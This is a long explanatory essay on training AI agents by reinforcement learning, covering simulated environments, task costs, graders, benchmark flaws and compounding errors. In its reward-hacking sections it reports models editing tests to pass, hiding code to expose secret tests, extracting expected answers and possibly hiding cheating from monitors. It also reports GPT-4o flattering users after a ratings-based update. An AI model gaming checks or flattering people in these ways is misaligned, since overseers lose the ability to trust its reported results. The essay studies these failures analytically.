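| Nothing, and the site never saves changes | 71.5% | Not reported |

Most clicks only open a page or a menu, which ordinary code can handle. Using the model only for saved changes, and checking each one against the site's rules, was almost as accurate as using it for everything and about nine times as fast (1,820 attempts per hour versus 210). The match figures measure only how faithfully each method ran the invented site, so a copy could score 100% and still treat credit notes in a way that no real accounting program does.

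Models can also simulate people, such as the customers in Qiao and colleagues' tests of changing tools. Barber and Denain found growing interest in training environments where the agent must converse with a user. Simulated people are harder to check because there is no reference run for a person. A Go program trained to be hard to beat avoids this problem because it can assume that its opponent plays as well as possible, and a copy of itself is the best stand-in for that opponent. The invoice agent instead needs practice with ordinary suppliers, who may ignore a letter for three weeks or answer the wrong question. A model playing a supplier will probably be quicker and more helpful than that.

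### Environments that a model designs for itself

A fixed set of environments also doesn't get harder as the agent improves, as self-play does, so an agent that can do all the tasks has nothing more to learn from them. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SPADE*, tried to restore this rising difficulty by having one language model both design the environments and solve them. The model writes each environment as a small Python program, with one function that starts it and another that takes an action and returns what happened and a score. It also writes a hint, and attempts the environment both with and without it.

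The solver is rewarded for completing the task and the designer for the gap:

designer's score = (solver's score with the hint) − (solver's score without it)

In an impossible environment, the solver scores 0 with or without the hint, so the gap is 0. The gap is also 0 if the solver always completes the environment, because it scores 1 both times. If the solver scores 0.9 with the hint and 0.3 without, the designer gets 0.6. The method therefore favours environments that are possible but too hard for the solver on its own. However, a puzzle whose answer is a random password would also score well if the hint gave the password away. Liu and colleagues include measures against reward hacking in their training recipe.

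Two additions mattered. The designer works from documents drawn from a large body of pretraining text, because a model that invents problems only from its own knowledge has trouble posing any that go beyond it. The designer also keeps a memory of the environments it has made. A model with 30 billion parameters trained with this method scored 5.3 points higher on average than with the best alternative that used fixed environments, across eight tests of mathematics, science, code and reasoning that it had not trained on. A separate version for tool use raised scores by 5.7 points on one test and 13.9 on another.

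This reproduces the adaptive side of self-play quite well. The environments are exact in that their code always does the same thing, but unlike the rules of Go, that code doesn't define the task people care about. Liu and colleagues also write that their environments are fully observed, meaning the agent sees the entire state at every step, which the invoice agent never does.

### What an attempt costs

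Office agents usually learn from a much cruder signal than AlphaGo Zero did. Under a common method called GRPO, which Liu and colleagues use, the developer lets the model attempt the same task many times and gives attempt i the weight

A_i = (r_i − mean) / (standard deviation)

where r_i is its score, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over all attempts at that task. Suppose 16 out of 64 attempts succeed, each scoring 1, and the rest score 0. Each successful attempt gets a weight of about 1.73 and each failed one about −0.58. Every action in a successful attempt gets the same 1.73, including the twenty minutes it spent in the wrong folder. Only over many attempts does it emerge which actions helped.

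If all 64 attempts get the same score, the weights carry no information. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees therefore asked for a success rate of at least 2% to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested dropping a task once the rate reaches about 70%.

All these attempts cost money. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, worked out how much for Mechanize, the company behind the $2,400 estimate mentioned earlier:

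- They expected a typical attempt to produce 500,000 tokens within a year. At $15 per million tokens, that is $7.50.
- With 64 attempts per task, it is $480.
- If the laboratory reuses the task in five training runs, it is $2,400.

Erdil and colleagues projected the length of an attempt. In August 2025 the company's tasks ran to about 100,000 tokens, which by the same calculation comes to $480 per task. They multiplied this by five because Epoch AI had found that transcripts were growing about fivefold a year. The $15 was xAI's price for output from its model Grok 4, which they treat as the revenue a laboratory gives up by training instead of selling the computing. That is reasonable for a laboratory that could sell all its computing, but the price includes a profit margin. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out the cost of reading, and an agent rereads its record many times. At $3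 per million tokens the total would be $480, and at ten reuses $4,800.

From this they concluded that laboratories should pay much more for each task, a few thousand dollars within about a year, because a cheap and badly made task wastes the computing used on it. Mechanize sells such tasks, and the article ends by inviting engineers to apply for jobs, but the reasoning still makes sense, especially given how impossible tasks affected learning on the copied websites. Some months later, Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly quoted prices of up to $2,000, which is higher than mass production would suggest but lower than the prediction.

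By the same calculation, agent developers could afford AlphaGo Zero's number of attempts but not its search. At $7.50 each, 4.9 million attempts would cost about $37 million, or 0.2% of the $19 billion that OpenAI is projected to spend on computing for research and development in 2026. To search, a developer could save the state of a container after every step and try other continuations from there. For one 200-step attempt at one task, running 1,600 continuations from each step to the end would cost about $1.2 million. AlphaGo Zero never had to finish its simulations, because the estimate v replaced the rest of the game, and training on millions of exact results had made that estimate reliable. An equally reliable estimate of whether a half-finished reconciliation will come out right would need a similar number of scored results, and reconciliations are hard to score.

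### Whether copies can replace the real thing

Some researchers think better copies are the wrong goal. In a 2025 post called "Sporks of AGI", the roboticist Sergey Levine argued that robots need large amounts of real-world experience, which simulations, videos of people and recordings made with hand-held grippers can only supplement. These substitutes help only where the behaviour they teach also works on the real robot and the model treats the substitute and the real situation as the same. More capable models are better at telling the two apart, so less of what they learn from the substitute carries over. A developer can hide the differences from the model, but that withholds information it could have used.

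For the invoice agent, this would mean that a strong model learns to handle invented suppliers and real ones as two separate skills. Levine's objection applies less to the software, because a container can run the same program the firm uses, whereas a simulated kitchen only approximates friction. The objection is strongest for the parts of the environment that are hardest to copy, which are the people and the firm's untidy records.

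Levine has an interest in the question, since Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed him, introduces him as a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, a company that builds general models for robots. Readers raised good objections under the post. One pointed out that tennis players develop most of their skill in drills before facing real opponents, so the useful question is how much real experience a learner needs. Another suggested that simulations might improve faster than models' ability to tell them from reality. World Labs' *Real-to-sim-to-real (R2S2R) as a scalable engine for training and evaluating robot policies* (2026) claims that robots learned complex manipulation tasks with no real-world training data. If that holds up, it is direct evidence against Levine, but it is a company's account of early results with its own product.

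In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the AlphaGo Zero work, and Richard Sutton, who wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, argue that AI systems are close to exhausting what they can learn from human data. Imitation can't take a system far beyond the people it imitates, and a fixed method of generating artificial data doesn't solve this, because a stronger agent soon outgrows it. They say an agent has to learn from its own actions, with rewards based on the consequences. An expert who judges a plan before anyone tries it will mark down good ideas that the expert doesn't recognise.

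They admit that earlier agents trained in simulators never moved from closed problems with one precise reward to open-ended ones. They expect that to change because language models can now act through real software, and because many real-world measurements, such as costs, sales, error rates and exam results, can be used as rewards. They suggest that a neural network could select and combine these measurements to suit each user's goal, and that feedback on the user's satisfaction could correct the network over time.

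Silver and Sutton's main example doesn't quite support their forecast, which concerns areas where nobody has built an exact checker. AlphaProof, DeepMind's system for mathematics, started from about 100,000 formal proofs and generated a hundred million more by working with a proof-checking program that is as exact as the rules of Go. It therefore shows that learning from experience works where such a checker exists. Sutton has since co-founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continually from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he and his co-founder Khurram Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake".

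The invoice job does have good rewards of this kind. A supplier issues the credit note or disputes the letter, and an auditor finds a mistake or doesn't. But these results arrive weeks or months later, and a firm closes only four quarters a year. A thousand firms would provide 4,000 results a year, while AlphaGo Zero played more games than that every four minutes. Most firms would also object to an agent trying out bad ideas on their suppliers.

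### Training on live use

Companies have trained models on real users where the feedback is quick and mistakes cost little. Cursor, which makes a code editor, reported in September 2025 that it had used reinforcement learning on its autocomplete model, which suggests a programmer's next edit. The programmer accepts the suggestion with a keystroke or ignores it. In the scoring rule Cursor described, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and making no suggestion scores 0. If the chance of acceptance is q, the expected score of showing a suggestion is

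0.75q − 0.25(1 − q) = q − 0.25

so the model does best by staying silent whenever that chance is below a quarter. Cursor was handling over 400 million requests a day, and needed about two hours to release a new version and gather data for the next round of training. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers' acceptance rate rose by 28%.

Autocomplete has almost everything the invoice job lacks. Feedback comes within seconds, a bad suggestion causes only a moment's irritation, and there are hundreds of millions of attempts a day. Each attempt is also one short step, so it is clear which action to credit for the result. In robotics, where attempts are longer, Levine said in the 2026 conference talk *Robotic Learning with Autonomous Data* that most systems still learn mainly from human demonstrations, although recent methods let robots improve from their own experience on the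 job.

Users' reactions can also mislead. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had begun to flatter people and agree with almost anything. OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal that had kept flattery in check. The ratings came from real users, but they measured whether people liked an answer, which is easier to achieve than being right. An office manager who reads a confident summary and clicks "approve" gives the invoice agent the same kind of signal.

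## Automatic scores: word errors, wins, tests and graders

Cursor's accept key and ChatGPT's thumbs-up turn a person's reaction into a number. Scoring took less human effort in speech recognition, translation, vision and Go. Once people had prepared a test set or agreed on the rules of the game, a short program could score any system's output almost instantly, and every laboratory got the same score for the same output.

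### What the four fields counted

Speech researchers use the word error rate. A program lines up the system's text with the correct transcript and finds the smallest number of changes that would turn one into the other:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Word error rate is (S + D + I) / N, where S is the number of wrong words, D the number of missing words, I the number of extra words and N the number of words in the correct transcript. If a speaker says "their payment is late again" and the system writes "there payment late again then", it has got "their" wrong, left out "is" and added "then". That is three errors against five words, or an error rate of 60%. Writing "there" for "their" counts as much as a one-word mistake that reverses the meaning.

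BLEU compares a translation with one that a person made:

BLEU = 100 · B · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of the system's words that also occur in the human translation, p₂ is the same share for pairs of neighbouring words, and so on up to runs of four. B is a penalty that falls below 1 when the output is shorter than the human translation. Suppose the human translation is "the supplier sent the invoice twice". The output "the supplier sent the bill twice" has shares of 5/6, 3/5, 2/4 and 1/3, and scores 54. The output "the supplier sent the invoice late" scores 76, although it gets the facts wrong. Researchers calculate BLEU over thousands of sentences, so scoring errors like this partly cancel out, but BLEU remains a rough measure.

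Vision researchers used top-5 error, which allows a system five guesses because a photograph labelled "desk" may also show a lamp and a keyboard. Go has a simpler score, a win or a loss, determined by the rules.

### Training losses and evaluation scores

When people say that these fields had a "dense metric", they can mean either the training loss that the training procedure uses to adjust the network or the evaluation score that researchers use to compare finished systems.

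A translation network gives every possible next word fragment a probability. The loss for that position is −log₂ q, where q is the probability it gave to the fragment in the human translation. If q is 1/4 the loss is 2, and if q is 1/2 the loss is 1. Each fragment has its own loss, so a 20-word sentence provides at least 20 separate corrections. This training doesn't use BLEU, which would be hard to train on because a tiny change to one parameter usually leaves every word of the output the same. The score then stays the same too, so it doesn't show which way to adjust the parameter.

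Google tried training on a score close to BLEU when it built its 2016 translation system. It used reinforcement learning, which doesn't need a smooth score. BLEU rose slightly, but people who compared the translations saw no improvement.

| Field | Signal during training | Score for comparing systems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speech | One correction per letter or word fragment | Word error rate on shared recordings |
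| Translation | One correction per word fragment | BLEU on shared sentences |
| Vision | One correction per photograph | Top-5 error on shared photographs |
| Go | Move targets from the search and the final result, for every position | Wins against other programs |
| Agents that copy successful trajectories | One correction per word fragment of each action | Benchmarks with tests, rubrics or human judges |
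| Agents in reinforcement learning | Usually one score per attempt | The same kinds of benchmark |

In speech, translation and vision, the shared evaluation score was a separate advantage, unlike the training loss, which came with the paired data. Lüscher and colleagues could use the score to compare a hybrid recogniser with an end-to-end network on the same recordings and say which was better, even though the two systems had almost nothing in common internally. Without such a score, the two camps could have argued for years about whose demonstration was more impressive.

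Agents trained with reinforcement learning also differ from speech and translation systems because the same kind of grader often scores them in both training and evaluation. BLEU's faults did limited harm because hardly anyone trained on it. If a grader for agents has a fault, training teaches the agent to exploit it, and the exploit then looks like progress on an evaluation with the same fault.

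### Verifier's law and the invoice job

Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* starts from the observation that some solutions are much easier to check than to find. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but only a moment to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do, and a new diet takes seconds to propose but years to test. Wei concludes that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, which he calls verifier's law. He predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify.

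He lists five properties that make a task verifiable. The invoice job does quite differently on its two halves.

| Property | Reconciling the figures | Writing to the suppliers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Objective truth: everyone agrees what a good solution is | Mostly, once someone decides whether two euros matter | On false accusations yes, on tone no |
| Fast to verify: a few seconds per solution | Yes, if a correct reconciliation already exists | A person needs minutes, and the supplier's answer takes weeks |
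| Scalable: many solutions at once | Yes | Only with a model as the judge |
| Low noise: the check tracks real quality | Good, though totals can match by accident | Poor |
| Continuous reward: easy to rank many solutions | Yes, by the share of invoices matched correctly | Hard beyond good, acceptable and bad |

Most of the good marks in the middle column depend on work done beforehand, which Wei calls front-loading. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to check, and enough test cases make a program easy to check. A bookkeeper could likewise carefully reconcile one firm's accounts for a quarter, and a program could then compare a thousand attempts with her result. But she would have to repeat this for the next firm, and the preparation takes about as long as the job.

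Wei supports the law by observing that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them. He also notes that benchmarks without the first four properties struggle to become popular, which weakens the argument. If researchers rarely build hard-to-verify benchmarks, we can't tell from the record how AI does on them. Naam similarly argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that tests a machine can mark favor clear-cut tasks, so forecasts extrapolated from them overstate what AI can do in messier work.

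Wei also equates being able to verify solutions with being able to create a reinforcement learning environment, but office work requires more than verification. A developer with a perfect answer key for the accounts still needs a copy of the accounting software for the agent to work in. For tasks that can only be marked right or wrong, Wei suggests averaging the results over many examples. This gives a smooth evaluation score but doesn't help much with training, because the average doesn't show which of two failed attempts at the same task came closer.

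### Four kinds of grader

Tests are the simplest grader for agents. Each problem in SWE-bench, the set of real programming problems that SWE-bench Verified comes from, has two groups of tests. The first group fails on the original code and passes once the bug is fixed. The second passes both before and after, and catches fixes that break something else. The agent sees neither group, and it solves the problem only if every test passes. Tests are fast and objective, but they check only what their writer thought of. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions may pass the tests, but some of them make much better design decisions.

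A rubric is a list of criteria with points attached. If wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and cᵢ is 1 when the attempt meets it and 0 otherwise, then

score = Σ wᵢcᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Suppose a letter to a supplier earns 3 points for naming the right invoice, 3 for stating the right difference, 2 for asking for a credit note and 2 for politeness. A letter that gets only the difference wrong scores 7 out of 10, although sending it would be worse than sending nothing. A developer can require every criterion, as the APEX pass rate does, but then a nearly perfect letter scores the same as a blank page. Choosing weights takes work even when each quantity is easy to measure. According to *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and AJ, 2025), Google's chip-design system AlphaChip used a weighted sum of wire length, congestion and density, and its engineers needed extensive experiments to set the weights.

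In training, a language model usually decides whether an attempt meets each criterion. Patel and AJ report that OpenAI used a model with a rubric to judge some of Deep Research's training tasks, and that more than 260 doctors wrote rubrics for OpenAI's test of medical answers. Grading with rubrics extends automatic scoring to work that has no single right answer. However, the judge reads the agent's own description of what it did, so a confident report of a reconciliation that never happened can look just like a true one.

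A reward for intermediate progress scores the steps along the way. The websites that a language model generated for *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* worked like this. The reward for progress was α(Ψ′ − Ψ), a constant times the change in the share of the goal's conditions that held. Added up over a whole attempt, all the middle terms cancel and leave

α(Ψ_end − Ψ_start)

An agent that creates a payment record, deletes it and creates it again therefore gets no more reward for progress than one that creates it once. A simpler rule that rewarded every new record would have trained the agent to repeat the cycle forever.

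An automatic score can still measure the wrong thing. Patel and AJ describe a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. The score depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm learned to turn the red block upside down.

### How much one result can teach

A test that returns only pass or fail gives the training procedure very little to work with. The most information one result can carry, in bits, depends on the pass rate p:

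H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

At a pass rate of 50%, a pass/fail result gives an average of 1 bit of information, because both outcomes are equally likely. At 2%, it gives about 0.14 bits, because 98% of attempts fail.

| Pass rate | Most information per attempt | Chance that 64 attempts include both a pass and a failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0 bits | 0% |
| 2% | 0.14 bits | 73% |
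| 5% | 0.29 bits | 96% |
| 50% | 1 bit | Almost 100% |
| 70% | 0.88 bits | Almost 100% |
| 100% | 0 bits | 0% |

The third column matters because GRPO, the training method described in the last section, trains a model by comparing its attempts at the same task. At a 2% pass rate, the chance that all 64 attempts fail is 0.98⁶⁴, or about 27%. When that happens, the developer has paid for 64 attempts and the model learns nothing from them. With 128 attempts, the chance of at least one success rises to about 92%. This fits the minimum pass rate that Barber and Denain's interviewees asked for.

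A pass rate of zero also leaves it unclear whether the task is possible. One founder wanted another person to solve such a task without seeing the answer before trusting the task. Another interviewee suggested mixing tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, since the model may become able to solve the ones that look impossible as it improves on the others.

By this measure, an attempt at a task with a 70% success rate still gives six times as much information as an attempt at one with a 2% success rate, yet developers often drop the easier task and keep the harder one. But the formula measures only how surprising a result is, and a rare success on a hard task may be worth far more than a routine one.

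### Whether more computation makes up for it

The philosopher Toby Ord compared these numbers with pretraining in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). In pretraining, the model predicts the next token and then sees the right one, so it can learn from every token. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token provides at most about 16 bits of information, and a model that has already learned a lot gains perhaps 3. In reinforcement learning, the model may write 10,000 tokens of reasoning, or a million on a long task, before it gets its single bit of feedback. Ord concludes that pretraining offers between a thousand and a million times as much information for the same computation.

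The invoice agent would get even less information per token. If each attempt takes 500,000 tokens, the length Erdil and colleagues projected, 64 attempts use 32 million tokens. At a 2% pass rate, the results provide at most 9 bits, while the same number of tokens in pretraining would provide nearly 100 million.

Ord notes that these are upper limits, and that a model may fall well short of them in either kind of training. He adds that partial credit can carry more than one bit, though probably only a few useful ones, and that much of what pretraining teaches is worthless, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board. He guesses that reinforcement learning makes a model very good at the tasks it practises but adds little breadth. His example is a DeepMind program that played Go better than any person but could not play even tic-tac-toe.

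His second argument uses measured results. Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, starts from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Both show accuracy on a mathematics competition. In one, OpenAI varied the computation spent on reinforcement learning, and in the other the computation the model used to answer, known as inference. A hundredfold increase in inference raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%. A hundredfold increase in training raised it only from about 33% to 66%, roughly half as much. If both lines are straight on a logarithmic scale, then

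equivalent increase in inference ≈ √(increase in training)

so 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning is worth about 100 times as much inference. The training curve for OpenAI's next model, o3, roughly agrees, with accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% over a ten-thousandfold increase.

Early gains were still cheap, because reinforcement learning began at about 1% of the cost of pretraining. Increasing it tenfold raised the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pretraining. Once the two cost the same, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the total from 2 to 11, or 5.5 times. A chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4 had reached this point in July 2025. In October 2025, Ord expected that there would be perhaps one more tenfold increase after GPT-5 and that further gains would then no longer be cheap.

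The two arguments don't fit together neatly. If reinforcement learning gave a constant ten-thousandth as much information as pretraining, the curve would shift to the right and keep the same slope. The slope gets shallower only if the shortage of information grows during training, which can happen when attempts get longer but each still ends in a single pass or fail.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replied that the evidence for the 10,000 figure is thin, because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes and there were only a few points for estimating a slope. Better methods can also change the slope. In one published comparison, a newer algorithm improved more than twice as much as GRPO each time the computation was multiplied by the same factor. That would roughly close the gap that Ord found, although the experiments used far less computation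 than o1 or o3.

The reply accepts that models gain from reinforcement learning largely by making good use of longer reasoning, which adds to the cost of every use. But the price of a given ability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. In April 2025, one model needed about 43 million tokens to get 27% of the problems right on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions. By December, another needed about 5 million tokens for the same score, at about a third of the cost.

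Progress since then hasn't slowed as Ord expected. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes a November 2026 study by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. This doesn't refute Ord's slopes, because METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI systems doing AI research, and developers also improved their methods and tasks. But the end of easy gains was a poor guide to progress over the following year.

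### When correct answers fail and wrong ones pass

A wrong result is worse than an uninformative one. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of the most widely used coding benchmark. OpenAI had already cleaned up the benchmark in 2024, when it had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500. In the new audit, at least six engineers examined each of the 138 problems that the model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of these problems.

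About 35.5% of the audited problems had tests so narrow that they rejected correct solutions for differing in some detail. One problem asked for a diagram tool to read Python's type hints. Its tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so any solution that used another name failed. A further 18.8% had tests that were too wide, checking for behavior the description didn't ask for. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three faults.

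About 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%, are flawed. A model that solved all the others and none of these would score about 84%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and part of the last few points came from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged nearly impossible. On one of them, its reasoning included a detail from the software's release notes that gave the name of a parameter the tests required. Every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce the human fix, or exact details of the description, for at least some problems.

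OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public problems. AI agents then investigated each flagged problem, and a researcher made the final decision. This process judged 200 problems broken (27.4% of the 731), while experienced engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken.

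The best models' scores on this benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the problems are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, even if it passed every sound one. Some of the broken problems had tests so loose that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's problems, and the agents in only 4.1%. Models may have passed other broken problems by copying. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models took solutions from the projects' commit histories.

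These faults also affect training, because developers build practice tasks from pull requests in the same way. Programmers write the tests in a pull request to check one particular change, not to judge every possible solution. An agent trained on narrow tests is penalized for correct work and rewarded for guessing the names the original programmer used.

### Reward hacking

Barber and Denain's interviewees named reward hacking as their top concern about training tasks. An agent may search the web for the solution or find the finished fix in later versions of the code. One interviewee said that "high reward must mean the task was actually solved, not hacked." A founder said a grader needs many rounds of checking before it is safe, and developers still treat it as a priority although models have become less prone to cheating. Patel and AJ add that engineers often learn about a loophole only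 after a model has used it. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for instance, sometimes edited the tests to make them pass.

Reward hacking does the most damage on hard tasks. If an agent solves 2% of its attempts and the grader also passes 5% of the failures, 1,000 attempts produce 20 real successes and 49 false ones, so 71% of the passes are wrong. GRPO makes this worse when successes are rare. If only one attempt in a group of 64 passes, it gets a training weight of √63, or about 7.9, while each failure gets about −0.13. If that attempt passed by editing a test file, training mostly reinforces editing test files.

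METR ran into the same problem when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before the model's release. METR (2026) found that the model tried to cheat more often than any other public model it had tested with its standard harness. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that would reveal the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long humans take on tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating attempts.

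| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Excluding the attempts removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. In January, METR (2026) had tried to prevent such problems by changing or removing tasks in its test suite that were confusing, badly scored or easy to hack.

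How often models cheat varies a lot, so cheating isn't an inevitable result of this kind of training. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that on CheatBench, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety, Claude Opus 5.5 cheated 11% of the time, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 39%, DeepSeek and Gemini 75%, and Grok 78%. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on the benchmark, says that instructions such as "do your own work" sometimes help. He also warns that training may teach models to hide their cheating from monitors, in which case a low measured rate could mean either that a model is honest or that it hides its cheating.

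The obvious hack for the invoice agent is to mark every discrepancy as resolved. A program that compares the accounts with a bookkeeper's answer key would catch this, but a manager reading the agent's summary probably wouldn't.

### Models that judge their own work

One objection to verifier's law is that people learn without exact scores. A letter-writer gets only occasional, vague reactions, but she learns from them because she can judge her own drafts. If a model can learn to do the same, it only needs outside feedback from time to time to correct its judgement.

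Random mistakes by a grader slow learning down without misdirecting it. If a grader is right 80% of the time whatever the attempt looks like, good attempts pass 80% of the time and bad ones 20%, so over enough attempts training still favours the good ones. Consistent mistakes are more dangerous. If the grader always passes a confident summary, the agent learns to write confident summaries, and more attempts only speed this up. Noisy feedback is therefore enough only if the agent can't find a pattern in the grader's mistakes, and reinforcement learning is very good at finding such patterns.

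Patel and AJ expected better models to make better judges, because a model that reasons well also understands a rubric better. Results from 2026 support this for mathematics. In *AgentV-RL*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to check solutions in two directions. It follows the steps from the problem to the answer, then works back from the answer to check that every condition is met. It can also run Python code to check a calculation. They trained it on about 15,000 worked examples of checking, then used reinforcement learning on 50,000 more cases, with a reward of 1 when its verdict matched the known truth and −1 when it didn't.

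To test it, the researchers had another model write 128 solutions to each problem, and the judge picked one. The table gives the percentage of problems for which the chosen solution was right.

| Judge | MATH500 | GSM8K | Gaokao 2023 | AIME 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward model with 70 billion parameters, which only outputs a score | 55.4 | 91.5 | 44.4 | 40.0 |
| Process model with 7 billion, which scores each step | 70.2 | 95.4 | 54.3 | 46.7 |
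| Qwen3 with 4 billion, ordinary reasoning mode | 72.4 | 92.2 | 51.9 | 36.7 |
| Qwen3 with 4 billion, after the verifier training | 79.0 | 93.3 | 57.4 | 53.3 |

The small trained judge beat the much larger reward model on all four tests. On MATH500, though, 17 points of its 23.6-point lead were there before the special training, since the ordinary reasoning model already scored 72.4. Letting the judge reason seems to have helped more than the training did. The training's largest gain was on AIME, where it amounted to 5 more problems out of 30.

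The experiment still relied on exact scores, because every verdict in training was checked against a known answer. It also measured how well a judge chooses among finished solutions, which is easier than grading an agent during training, when the agent has thousands of attempts to find the judge's weaknesses.

Tasks that require judgement and have no answer key seem harder for models. METR included such tasks in the evaluations behind *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

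A letter to a supplier is harder to grade than a mathematics problem but easier than a philosophical argument. A judge with access to the accounts could check that the invoice exists, that the difference is right and that the supplier hasn't already sent a credit note. Mistakes on these points do the most harm, and a developer can train a judge to find them by planting known errors in otherwise correct letters. The judge can't tell from the accounts whether the letter will annoy a supplier of twenty years' standing, though the office manager knows.

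## Errors that accumulate and errors that cannot be undone

Some of an AI agent's mistakes cannot be undone, such as sending a letter that annoys a long-standing supplier or paying the wrong account. Mistakes in the earlier fields did less harm. A speech recogniser that writes "there" instead of "their" spoils one word of one transcript. When AlphaGo Zero lost a practice game, it stored the result and started another. Even in NetHack, a dungeon game in which a character's death is permanent, the player can start again with a new character.

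Discussions of long tasks often confuse three problems. Small errors accumulate, so an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will still make at least one error in 63% of its hundred-step attempts. Some errors can be corrected, such as a wrong figure in a draft spreadsheet. Others, such as a wrong payment, have effects that continue after the task ends. An agent that is excellent at correcting its spreadsheets could still be unfit to pay bills.

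### What imitation costs over a long task

The theory of accumulating errors comes from imitation learning, in which a learner copies an expert's actions, as agents do when developers train them on recorded trajectories. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the learner's errors can compound. Suppose a task has T steps, and the learner picks a different action from the expert with probability ε in the situations that the expert got into. In use, the learner's first mistake may take it somewhere the expert never went. Its training gave it no guidance there, so it may go wrong at every later step too. If a wrong step costs at most 1, then

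J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

where J is the expected cost of a whole attempt. The learner has a chance of roughly Tε of slipping at some point, and one slip can spoil up to T steps.

With T = 100 and ε = 0.01, the extra cost is at most 100. That is a useless guarantee, since a learner that got every step wrong would do no worse. The likely cost is lower. If the learner never recovers from its first mistake, the expected number of wrong steps is

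T − (1 − ε)(1 − (1 − ε)^T) / ε

or about 37. A milder example, by Kääriäinen, has a learner that predicts a sequence and uses its own last output as the next input. His formula gives about 29 mistakes, which is what happens if each output is a yes or a no and a second mistake cancels the first.

| Case, with T = 100 and ε = 0.01 | Expected extra cost |
| --- | --- |
| Upper limit T²ε | 100 |
| The learner never recovers from its first mistake | 37 |
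| A second mistake cancels the first | 29 |
| Each mistake costs at most 5 to repair | at most 5 |
| Each mistake costs at most 1 | at most 1 |

The quadratic growth is easier to see at a lower error rate. With ε = 0.001, a learner that never recovers gets about 4.9 steps wrong in a 100-step task and 18.8 in a 200-step task, nearly four times as many.

The last two rows come from Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. They replaced one factor of T with a number u:

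J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + uTε

Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of the task if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can get back on track within a few steps, u stays small however long the task is. If nobody can, u may be as large as T, and the limit is T²ε again. So u depends mostly on the task. It is small for a wrong figure in a draft spreadsheet and very large for deleting the only copy of the bank statements.

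The better limit also requires ε to be the error rate in the situations the learner gets itself into, not the ones the expert got into. Ross and colleagues' method, DAgger, achieves this in rounds. The learner first trains on the expert's attempts. Then it acts for itself, the expert marks the right action for each situation it reached, and the learner trains again on everything gathered so far. The proof requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to T. For the invoice job, a bookkeeper would have to look repeatedly at supplier accounts the agent had muddled and say what she would do next. A stronger model could do this more cheaply. Reinforcement learning needs no such expert, because the model learns from its own attempts, including its mistakes.

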